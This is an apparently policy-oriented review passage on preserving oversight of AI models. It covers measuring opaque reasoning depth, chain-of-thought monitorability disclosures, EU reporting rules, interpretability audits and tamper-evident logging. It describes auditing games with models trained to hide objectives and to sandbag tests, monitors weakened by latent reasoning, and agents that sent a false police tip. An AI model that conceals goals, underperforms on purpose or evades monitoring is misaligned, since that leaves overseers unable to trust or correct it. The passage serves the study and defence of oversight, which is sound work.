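Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer, which increases the depth by about 1% in this example, while adding a second loop doubles it. Redwood Research estimates from open models and trends in computing that the depth of standard transformers would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Going from one loop to four would therefore increase depth as much as six to eight years of that growth.

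The measure is also more precise than a ban on recurrence, which could rule out Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that usually carries hidden information forward from token to token. Engineers can rearrange Mamba's calculations so that most run in parallel, and its depth is only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

### Where the measure goes wrong

Estimates of depth vary with the counting method. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976. A detailed calculation by Redwood Research gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model, mainly because Redwood counts more work as a single step. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both. OpenAI's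 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar comparison in response to concerns about GPT-6 Astra, saying its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The depth count can overstate a model's capacity for hidden reasoning, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice rescales a set of 16 numbers through a series of repeated steps. Each series adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. But each series handles so few numbers, and has no learned weights, that it cannot hide any significant reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition. Without the rescaling, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. A company in this position could explain the exception without revealing much, but a regulator that applied a fixed limit would need someone able to judge the explanation.

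The measure can also be too lenient. Some looped designs let a new token read internal numbers from the later loops of earlier tokens. Information can then pass through the loops on one token and go through them again from the first loop on the next, so the depth grows with the length of the text. An assessor who only multiplied by the number of loops would miss this. Agents that share internal numbers may also exchange a lot of information while adding few steps to the longest path. For such groups, Redwood Research suggests also measuring the total computing they do between readable messages.

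The main limitation of depth is that it ignores how training changes the text. If a model's chain of thought degenerates into gibberish during training, the model's depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way so that an assessor can determine depth before training starts, and they present it as a complement to tests of monitorability. A model with low depth has to write to reason at length, but what it writes may still be of little use to a reader.

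These faults matter less for the biggest changes than for moderate ones. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. The model with 1,000 latent steps is about 300 times deeper, so a regulator could set a limit well inside the gap, where miscounting a few thousand steps would not matter. Looped models are harder to separate from ordinary ones. A 60-layer model that runs twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, and it is not obvious why a rule should treat them differently.

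### What developers would have to do

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to take monitorability into account when choosing an architecture. A company that releases a model without a monitorable chain of thought might record that decision in the system card, the safety document it publishes with the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, went slightly further in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight into models. That condition rarely holds when a new architecture makes a model cheaper or more capable. The brief also says that other considerations may override its advice, so a company could follow it and still switch to latent reasoning.

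Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make such a switch visible by having companies regularly publish the rough range of depths across their most capable general-purpose models, with an outside evaluator verifying it. The reports would cover every model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only staff use. Outsiders would hear about a new architecture while the company could still easily drop it.

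Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, perhaps every six months, and the experts could run their own experiments and publish the results. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe to monitor, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. The proposal does not set a maximum depth. A company could write a permissive policy and follow it, but critics could hold the company to what it had published.

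**Indicators of monitorability.** Depth says nothing about the quality of the text, which is the subject of a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Davies and Guest (2026), in the first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought and to report four indicators:

| Indicator | What the developer reports |
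|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the text than with the model's actions alone |

Uplift shows whether the text is worth protecting. If a monitor catches 60% of sabotage attempts from an agent's actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If uplift fell close to zero in later models, either because the text had become useless or because monitors had become very good at detecting sabotage from actions alone, an architecture rule would lose most of its purpose.

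The November version, by Davies and Bearman, makes outside access a fifth indicator, which also covers details of the architecture because a model may now write a chain of thought without depending on it. Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish. No company reports all the indicators, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the results.

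### The monitorability tax

Disclosure may not be enough if readable reasoning is expensive. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call a developer's overall cost of keeping its models monitorable the "monitorability tax". If a latent-reasoning model could do the same work with half the computing, a company that stayed with text would pay twice as much for computing on each task as a rival that switched.

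This creates a coordination problem. Every company might prefer that all models remain monitorable, but still switch for fear that the others will. If they all switch, they all lose a safety tool without gaining an advantage over one another. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would help, because each company could see whether its competitors were still accepting the disadvantages of keeping their models monitorable. They also note that OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra drew heavy criticism and that OpenAI released the model anyway, so reputational pressure may not be enough.

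Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, match the remedy to the size of the tax. If the tax is small, companies may be able to keep a voluntary agreement. A larger tax would require domestic policy. For example, a government could require monitorable reasoning in the most capable models, or refuse to buy models without it. Developers in other countries would not be bound by these rules, so their options extend to an international agreement. All of these options depend on a way to check compliance, and Delaney and colleagues want governments to start building one before they choose a policy. They also want researchers to study how to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the current ones fail.

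An agreement that held for a few years and then broke down could do harm. Companies would have much more computing power by then, and they might all apply it at once to architectures they had been avoiding. Capabilities could then jump just as the readable text disappeared. On the other hand, regulators and researchers would have had several more years to study models they could partly read.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from a legal perspective in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that progress in capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They begin with the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. An investigator would want to know whether the agents had worked out that the tip was false before they sent it. The log of their actions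 shows that they sent it. Their written reasoning, if accurate, could also show why, which is the fourth and hardest level of recording in the IEEE draft standard on transparency. If the agents had reasoned in latent steps instead, the investigator would have to infer their reasoning from stored activations, assuming anyone had stored them.

### What companies must report in the European Union

The EU already has a related reporting duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's requirements for such models. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report covers the model's architecture in outline, its capabilities, and the company's assessment of the risks and its safeguards.

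The report should also describe developments that change the wider picture of risk. The code's examples include new architectures that markedly improve capability or efficiency, and information that bears on how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that has become harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observes that the code has in effect turned what Korbak et al. requested in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office.

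A signatory that adopted latent reasoning would therefore have to tell the regulator, but it could still sell the model if it kept the risks acceptable in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office still has to work largely with the companies' own definitions, which are hard to compare. Two companies could both report that their models' reasoning remained legible but mean different things by "legible". A shared measure such as depth would address part of this problem, and the AI Office could ask for it without telling companies how to build their models.

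### Trade secrets and hollow text

Companies have good reasons to keep their architectures and raw chains of thought private. Competitors can train models on another company's reasoning text, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has said sharing details of architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". They would therefore give access only to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators.

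Redwood Research thinks an evaluator could verify a company's depth report without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. This would keep the architecture more secret than a technical inspection would, but the evaluator would have to rely on what staff knew and were willing to say. Even a single published number can reveal something to competitors. If a company's reported depth suddenly tripled, they would learn that it had found a deeper design worth using. Redwood Research accepts that its plan would expose some intellectual property but considers the public interest more important.

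Publishing the reasoning text more widely could make it a less reliable record of how a model reasons. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure because companies might then train their models to produce reasoning that looks respectable. A legal requirement for clear English could have the same effect, which is one reason Sheffield and colleagues left legibility out of their definition of depth. A model under such pressure could meet both the depth limit and the legibility test with text that bore little relation to its reasoning.

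The text may also lose value without such pressure. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make systems monitorable were already weakening. If a rule froze today's architecture, developers could be left accepting the monitorability tax while the text became less informative to overseers each year.

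Korbak and colleagues are wary of unconditional promises to preserve the chain of thought in its present form. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, even if the text became less reliable as evidence, and a firm rule could prevent such training. A requirement to report depth and uplift avoids this problem because it does not commit anyone to a design. A limit on depth would need a review date or a condition like the Frontier Model Forum's, under which the preference for readable reasoning lasts only until researchers can learn as much by looking inside the model.

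## The case for free design with inspection of the inside

Regulators could also rely on inspecting models' internals now, without requiring readable reasoning. Developers could then choose any architecture, including one with latent reasoning, as long as auditors could study the inside of the finished network. One reason for this approach comes from *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which asks whether anyone can credibly say that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

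Design rules may also become outdated. A ban on recurrence written for transformers could block a safer design that nobody has invented yet, whereas auditors can record activations from almost any network. The network also computes with its activations, while a chain of thought may leave out the part of the computation that matters. Reports of a model's opaque serial depth would still help auditors decide where to look, without limiting what a company could build.

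### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, trial-and-error searches for failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Searches guided by that information |
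| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the weights, but not to copy them | Attacks that use gradients, study of the activations, extra training |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same tests, with freedom to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision, and choosing better tests |

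Gradients make attacks much more powerful. An auditor with only black-box access has to find changes that make an image network fail by trial and error. With gradients, a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, then change every pixel in the most damaging direction. Fine-tuning (extra training) can reveal whether a model that refuses a dangerous request still has the knowledge to fulfil it.

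Casper and colleagues also discuss a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor can find examples of this by querying the chatbot but can't rule it out. If no classifier could predict from the chatbot's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike. Company records can also help the auditor know which biases to test for, for example by showing that the people who rated answers during training were an unrepresentative group.

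More access helps with some audit questions more than others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access. One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries usually cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs.

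Queries also revealed most of the flaws in a blinded test of models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using queries alone and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs. Access to the weights of two unflawed networks barely improved its descriptions of them. However, these models had only 25 inputs, and the flaws affected many ordinary patients. Queries are much less likely to expose a language model that misbehaves only in a rare situation.

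### How auditors interpret activations

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the observation that a network often represents a concept as a direction in its activations. The simplest tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations. Researchers might train one to distinguish activations collected from lies and honest replies, and its weights then describe the direction that best separates the two. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, looks for directions without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called "features", from a large dictionary. People or other models then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

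A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can add the probe's direction to the activations, which they call steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes AI agents that could carry out the whole process, from building the probe to testing it.

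Activation patching uses intervention to trace a circuit, meaning the set of components that together produce a behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the second sentence but replace the activation of one component with its activation from the first. They then calculate

effect = (score for "Paris" − score for "Rome", with the replacement) − (the same difference, without it)

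If the difference is 4 for the Eiffel Tower sentence and −3 for the Colosseum sentence, and the replacement raises the −3 to 2, the effect is 5 out of a possible 7. That component probably carries much of the information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Researchers repeat this for the other components, then check that removing any one part of the circuit makes it work less well.

**Natural language autoencoders.** A newer tool from Anthropic turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards a small error, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success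 by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the second copy does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the answer itself, and a separate method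 for tracing the influence of features supported this.

The descriptions also contain invented details. One mentioned a specific historical source that did not appear in the text the model was reading, although the text was about the right period. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur over several tokens. An accident investigator could use such a description as a lead, but would need other evidence before relying on it in a report.

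### Blind tests of auditors

The best evidence about these tools comes from auditing games, in which one group hides a problem in a model and another group tries to find it. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted an automated grader would reward. Its training texts included a fictional study of such graders' supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on these biases and conceal why.

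Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure may be partly due to the people on it. The training data may also have mattered more than the weights, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the data.

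Auditors did worse in a second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They looked for models that deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities, as a dangerous model might do to seem harmless. The group that built the models also gave harmless ones odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models. Probes gave some correct warnings but also reacted to the odd habits. Training a model on a single correct answer reliably brought out its hidden ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors couldn't treat every improvement as a sign of deceit.

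Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't replay a game once it knows the answer. AuditBench replaces the people with an AI agent, which investigates 56 versions of an open language model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and has been trained not to confess it. The agent makes ten guesses at the end and succeeds if one of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each version with each of 13 sets of tools.

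The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the model under audit continued them outside its usual chat format, where it tended to reveal more. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but made results slightly worse for models with stronger training against confession. Steering the models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

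These results weaken the case for internal tools, but they depend partly on the agent that used them. In one case the sparse autoencoder revealed features closely related to the hidden behaviour, concerning the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent failed to make the connection. The best-performing tools also require control over how text enters the model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

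Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model with the hidden objective to a different AI agent. Agents with the new autoencoder could identify the objective without seeing any training data. Agents could not reliably do this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the texts from the first stage of training, a simple search worked well and the new autoencoder added nothing. The new autoencoder is therefore most useful when a company refuses to show an auditor its data, although the auditor would still need enough access to train two copies of the model.

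In all these games, researchers planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours will also work on behaviours that arise naturally.

### What free design still has to provide

Even under free design, a network must meet some requirements, because an auditor can't inspect one that keeps changing or reconstruct one that left no record.

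**Stable weights.** If a model keeps learning in use, an audit may soon no longer describe the current network. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that future systems might update their weights between sessions. A developer could still allow such updates if it saved a copy of the weights each time and someone checked the new version. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

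**Recordable activations.** Storing every activation takes a lot of space. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 16-bit numbers per layer produces about a megabyte of activations per token, counting only the main list of numbers at each layer. An agent that processed a million tokens would produce about a terabyte. Developers could store only a sample of the activations or record only a few layers.

**Repeatable computation.** Saving the input, the random choices and the exact weights, then recomputing the activations when someone needs them, takes much less storage than saving the activations themselves. But if the computation isn't repeatable, one changed token can lead the replayed agent to take different actions from those that caused the accident.

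Neuromorphic hardware makes all three demands hard to meet. These chips imitate the brain by storing data and computing in the same place, and their artificial neurons exchange brief spikes instead of continuous values. In some designs, the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, also keep changing as the chip operates. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, explain that tiny differences in these weights can alter the behaviour of the whole network, so an auditor would struggle to freeze it, copy it or repeat an experiment. They suggest studying the network's activity over time, such as whether it remains stable and which groups of neurons spike together.

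A heart monitor that adapts to its wearer might need this kind of learning. A regulator that insisted on frozen weights would in effect ban the adaptation. It would not necessarily ban the chip, since IBM's NorthPole, which Kashif and colleagues count as neuromorphic, has run an ordinary language model with three billion parameters. For chips that must keep learning, a regulator would need different evidence, such as evidence of a fallback outside the network whose safety does not depend on the weights.

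### Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

A company could show auditors one model and sell another, or make a small change after the audit. The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. An auditor can record the hash of the inspected weights, and an inspector can later compare it with the hash of the weights in an aircraft's computer. The auditor should also hash the code, instructions and filters around the network, because changing these can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

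A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file a distant data centre is running. Hardware attestation addresses this by using processors that contain a secret key from their manufacturer. When a program starts, the processor calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs the result with the key, and outsiders can check the signature. The network runs at close to its normal speed and the weights stay private. However, outsiders have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from such machines using physical access, which the company under audit often has.

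A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For a given input, it then produces a proof that the output came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more computing than running the network. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but a collision-avoidance system that gives new advice every second could not wait minutes for each proof.

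These proofs also limit the network's arithmetic. They work with whole numbers in a finite range, whereas networks normally use decimals, so engineers multiply the weights and activations by a fixed number and round the results. If the multiplier is 1,000, a weight of 0.12345 becomes 123. Addition and multiplication then take fairly little computation to prove, but curved functions, such as the exponentials in attention, need lookup tables or approximations. A company that planned to use such proofs would therefore have a reason to choose a small network with simple activation functions. The auditor would have to inspect the rounded version, because that is the version the proof covers.

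Spot checks take fewer resources. An auditor picks logged requests at random, runs them through the inspected weights and compares the answers with those in the log. If the company had used a different model for 1% of requests, and that model gave different answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those requests about 95% of the time. This works only if the log is complete and the computation is repeatable, which gives companies another reason to build repeatable systems.

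Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect a related deception, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Detection was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. With the raw scores and all the hidden layers, they averaged roughly 0.7, and the layer nearest the input contained useful information that later layers had lost. Internal access can therefore help auditors check whether a developer is answering honestly, although a score of 0.7 is far from conclusive.

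### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much outsiders may see. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

For general-purpose models, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a large-scale risk. The Office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Act provides for fines if a company refuses.

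In Casper and colleagues' terms, Article 91 gives the office outside-the-box access and Article 92 gives it at least black-box access. Article 92 does not name weights or activations. The phrase about other technical means seems broad enough to cover them, but a company could argue that queries are sufficient. The AuditBench results would give that argument some support, though the office could reply that tests such as fine-tuning are impossible without deeper access. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

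An inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when investigators lack such powers. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

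### How much an inspection can prove

An auditor with full access would still need accepted standards for judging the results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same network did a task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. In activation patching, the choice between raw scores and probabilities can change which components appear most important. A company and an auditor could therefore patch the same network competently and disagree about which part caused a failure.

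Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that researchers can revise as the field learns. Some checks are already well known. For example, researchers can run an explanation method on a network with random weights and distrust the method if it finds an equally convincing explanation there. They can also test an explanation on new inputs and report where it fails. A regulator could require such checks before the field agrees on everything, much as medical regulators require a comparison group.

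Deep access also creates security problems. Someone who can see enough activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, and perhaps its weights, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A thief could then use the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These measures reduce the risk but give the company more influence over what the auditors can do. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need weights, so researchers have developed them largely on open models, although much of the concern is about powerful closed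 models.

It is harder to show that a danger is absent. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies that language models had been instructed to tell. The probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie, where 0.5 is guessing, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these other kinds, a model chose a different answer because the user had stated a harmful intention, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score could have wrongly concluded that a model was honest.

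Natural language autoencoders have a similar limitation. Even the best of them left about a fifth of the variation in activations unexplained, and that part could contain a dangerous plan. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on a later layer of the model with the hidden objective, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never the objective behind them. They knew from earlier research which layer to choose, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not.

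*Loss of Oversight* concludes that the more advanced white-box methods are not yet mature enough for broad use in safety-critical settings. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an audit can provide and consider the top two currently infeasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, regulators can give much more weight to a fault that auditors find and confirm by intervention than to an inspection that finds nothing. This is one reason Konrad and colleagues would not base approval on knowledge of a mechanism alone.

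## The case for judging tested behaviour and records

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not insist on explainable AI, because doctors already use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors trust a drug because trials show it works, and London would judge a diagnostic network the same way. He calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain something in return.

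### Trials instead of mechanisms

London's argument draws on medicine's poor record with explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials proved them wrong. Another trial tested high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

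London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to predict how a bridge will behave. His argument is therefore weaker for some safety-critical systems. An aircraft's motion follows known equations, so an engineer who can read a controller has a good chance of spotting a mistake in it. A doctor who reads a risk model often lacks the knowledge to spot its mistakes.

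London also reinterprets the pneumonia case that Caruana and colleagues use to support readable models. A model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death was correct about patients who received the usual care, and a hospital could have used it to find people for whom that care was not working. It could not show who was safe to send home, because the data did not cover untreated patients. London would limit each system to the decisions it has been tested for. But researchers first noticed the problem in a readable model. A trial of sending low-risk patients home could also have exposed it, though perhaps only after some of them had died.

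The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues made a related case in 2021 for rigorous validation in place of explanation. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accept that explanations can help people study a model in general, but doubt that an explanation can justify a single decision, because the user has to guess whether it makes sense. Ghassemi also worries that people trust explainable systems more even when those systems are less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

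Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between evaluation and explanation because a team can do both. They add that explanations might even save money by letting developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, arguing that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because the users of a complex machine need to know how it can fail.

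Trial results for a network may also go out of date sooner than those for a drug. A drug's chemistry stays the same, but a network's error rate may change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Hospitals would therefore need to test a network on their own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Research falls far short of this standard. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals test their models on data from outside the original source.

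### What approval would require

Konrad and colleagues argue that knowing how a network works is neither necessary nor sufficient for approving its use. Where people can check the outputs independently, they can judge the network without that knowledge, just as a hospital can judge a surgeon without a theory of how she thinks. The knowledge is also insufficient because it may not improve what the system does. They cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal activity more reliably than the model acted on them in its answers, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

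Supporters of judging AI by tested behaviour and records would approve a model only for particular uses, because its ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, management consultants did better work on many tasks with AI, but on one complex task, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it.

Konrad and colleagues set six requirements for approval. The examples below apply them to a network that looks for tumours in chest scans:

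| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| A defined domain of use | Screening adults with two named models of scanner |
| Independent checks | Outsiders run a trial at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Monitoring after release | Each hospital compares the network's results with later diagnoses |
| A named accountable party | The hospital group that uses the network answers for it |
| A route of appeal | A patient can ask for reasons and a second reading |
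| Power to withdraw | A named official suspends the network if it misses more than 3% of tumours |

Failing any one of these blocks approval, however well the system does on the others. Konrad and colleagues' proposal asks regulators to do much more than many do now. They cite a review which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, or 9%, had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release.

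Rules about tested behaviour should also outlast rules about architecture. In 2017, when the verification tool Reluplex was new, a regulator might reasonably have limited safety-critical networks to a few hundred ReLU neurons. Verification tools can now prove some properties of networks thousands of times larger, but builders would have to keep to the old limit until someone changed the rule. A limit on missed tumours would not need to change, because it applies to any design, whether a scorecard, a deep network or something not yet invented.

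The advantage is smaller than it looks, because someone has to turn a general rule into tests. The EU's late technical standards show how slow that can be. Tests also become outdated, for example when their questions leak into training data.

### Recorders in robots, cars and agents

Judging a system by its record still requires designing it to keep a record good enough to reconstruct what happened. In 2017 Marina Jirotka and Alan Winfield, who also worked on the IEEE transparency standard, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state.

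Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. For automated lane-keeping, UN Regulation 157 also requires a record of when the system was in control. An investigator could use these two records to establish that the automation was driving and did not brake. To find out whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the person but predicted their path wrongly, the investigator would also need the camera images and the list of objects it detected.

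Software agents need a different kind of recorder, because they act by calling other programs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs, but a system can keep extensive logs that still don't let anyone reconstruct its decisions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked credit applicants' identities. The system logged its tool calls, but staff could not match them to applicants, so the developers had to change every tool's interface to include a case number in each call.

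The agents also kept applying an outdated policy, so they demanded checks that some customers no longer needed. A person had to approve each new policy before the agents could use it, which delayed the update. A log that recorded only "policy checked" would not have shown this fault.

### Rebuilding one decision

Suppose a hospital's agent proposes an insulin dose, a nurse approves it and a pump delivers it. The patient's blood sugar then falls dangerously low. Adapted to this case, the scheme that Guda and colleagues describe would call for a log like this, with the patient's case number and the time on every entry:

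| Entry | What the log holds | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, and the versions of the model and its instructions | Which system made the decision |
| 2 | The dosing protocol retrieved, with its version and approval date | Whether the protocol was current |
| 3 | A call to the laboratory system, and its reply: blood sugar 14.2 | What information the agent received |
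| 4 | The proposed dose, 12 units, and the factors the agent gave for it | What the agent recommended |
| 5 | The nurse's identity, the screen shown and the approval | What the nurse knew |
| 6 | The command to the pump and the pump's confirmation | What the patient received |

If the true blood sugar was 4.2, entry 3 shows that the error arose in the laboratory system or its connection to the agent. If entry 3 is correct and the protocol in entry 2 allows only 6 units for that reading, the agent made the mistake, and entry 5 shows whether the nurse had enough information to catch it.

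The factors in entry 4 are the agent's own account and may not reflect what determined the dose. The investigator can test them by running the saved model again with one input changed. If the dose falls to zero when the blood sugar input is changed to 4.2, the false reading probably caused the overdose. The test requires the exact model, the complete inputs and repeatable computation, but no understanding of the weights.

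**Making tampering visible.** Each entry can include a hash, like the one an auditor records for a set of weights. It covers the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

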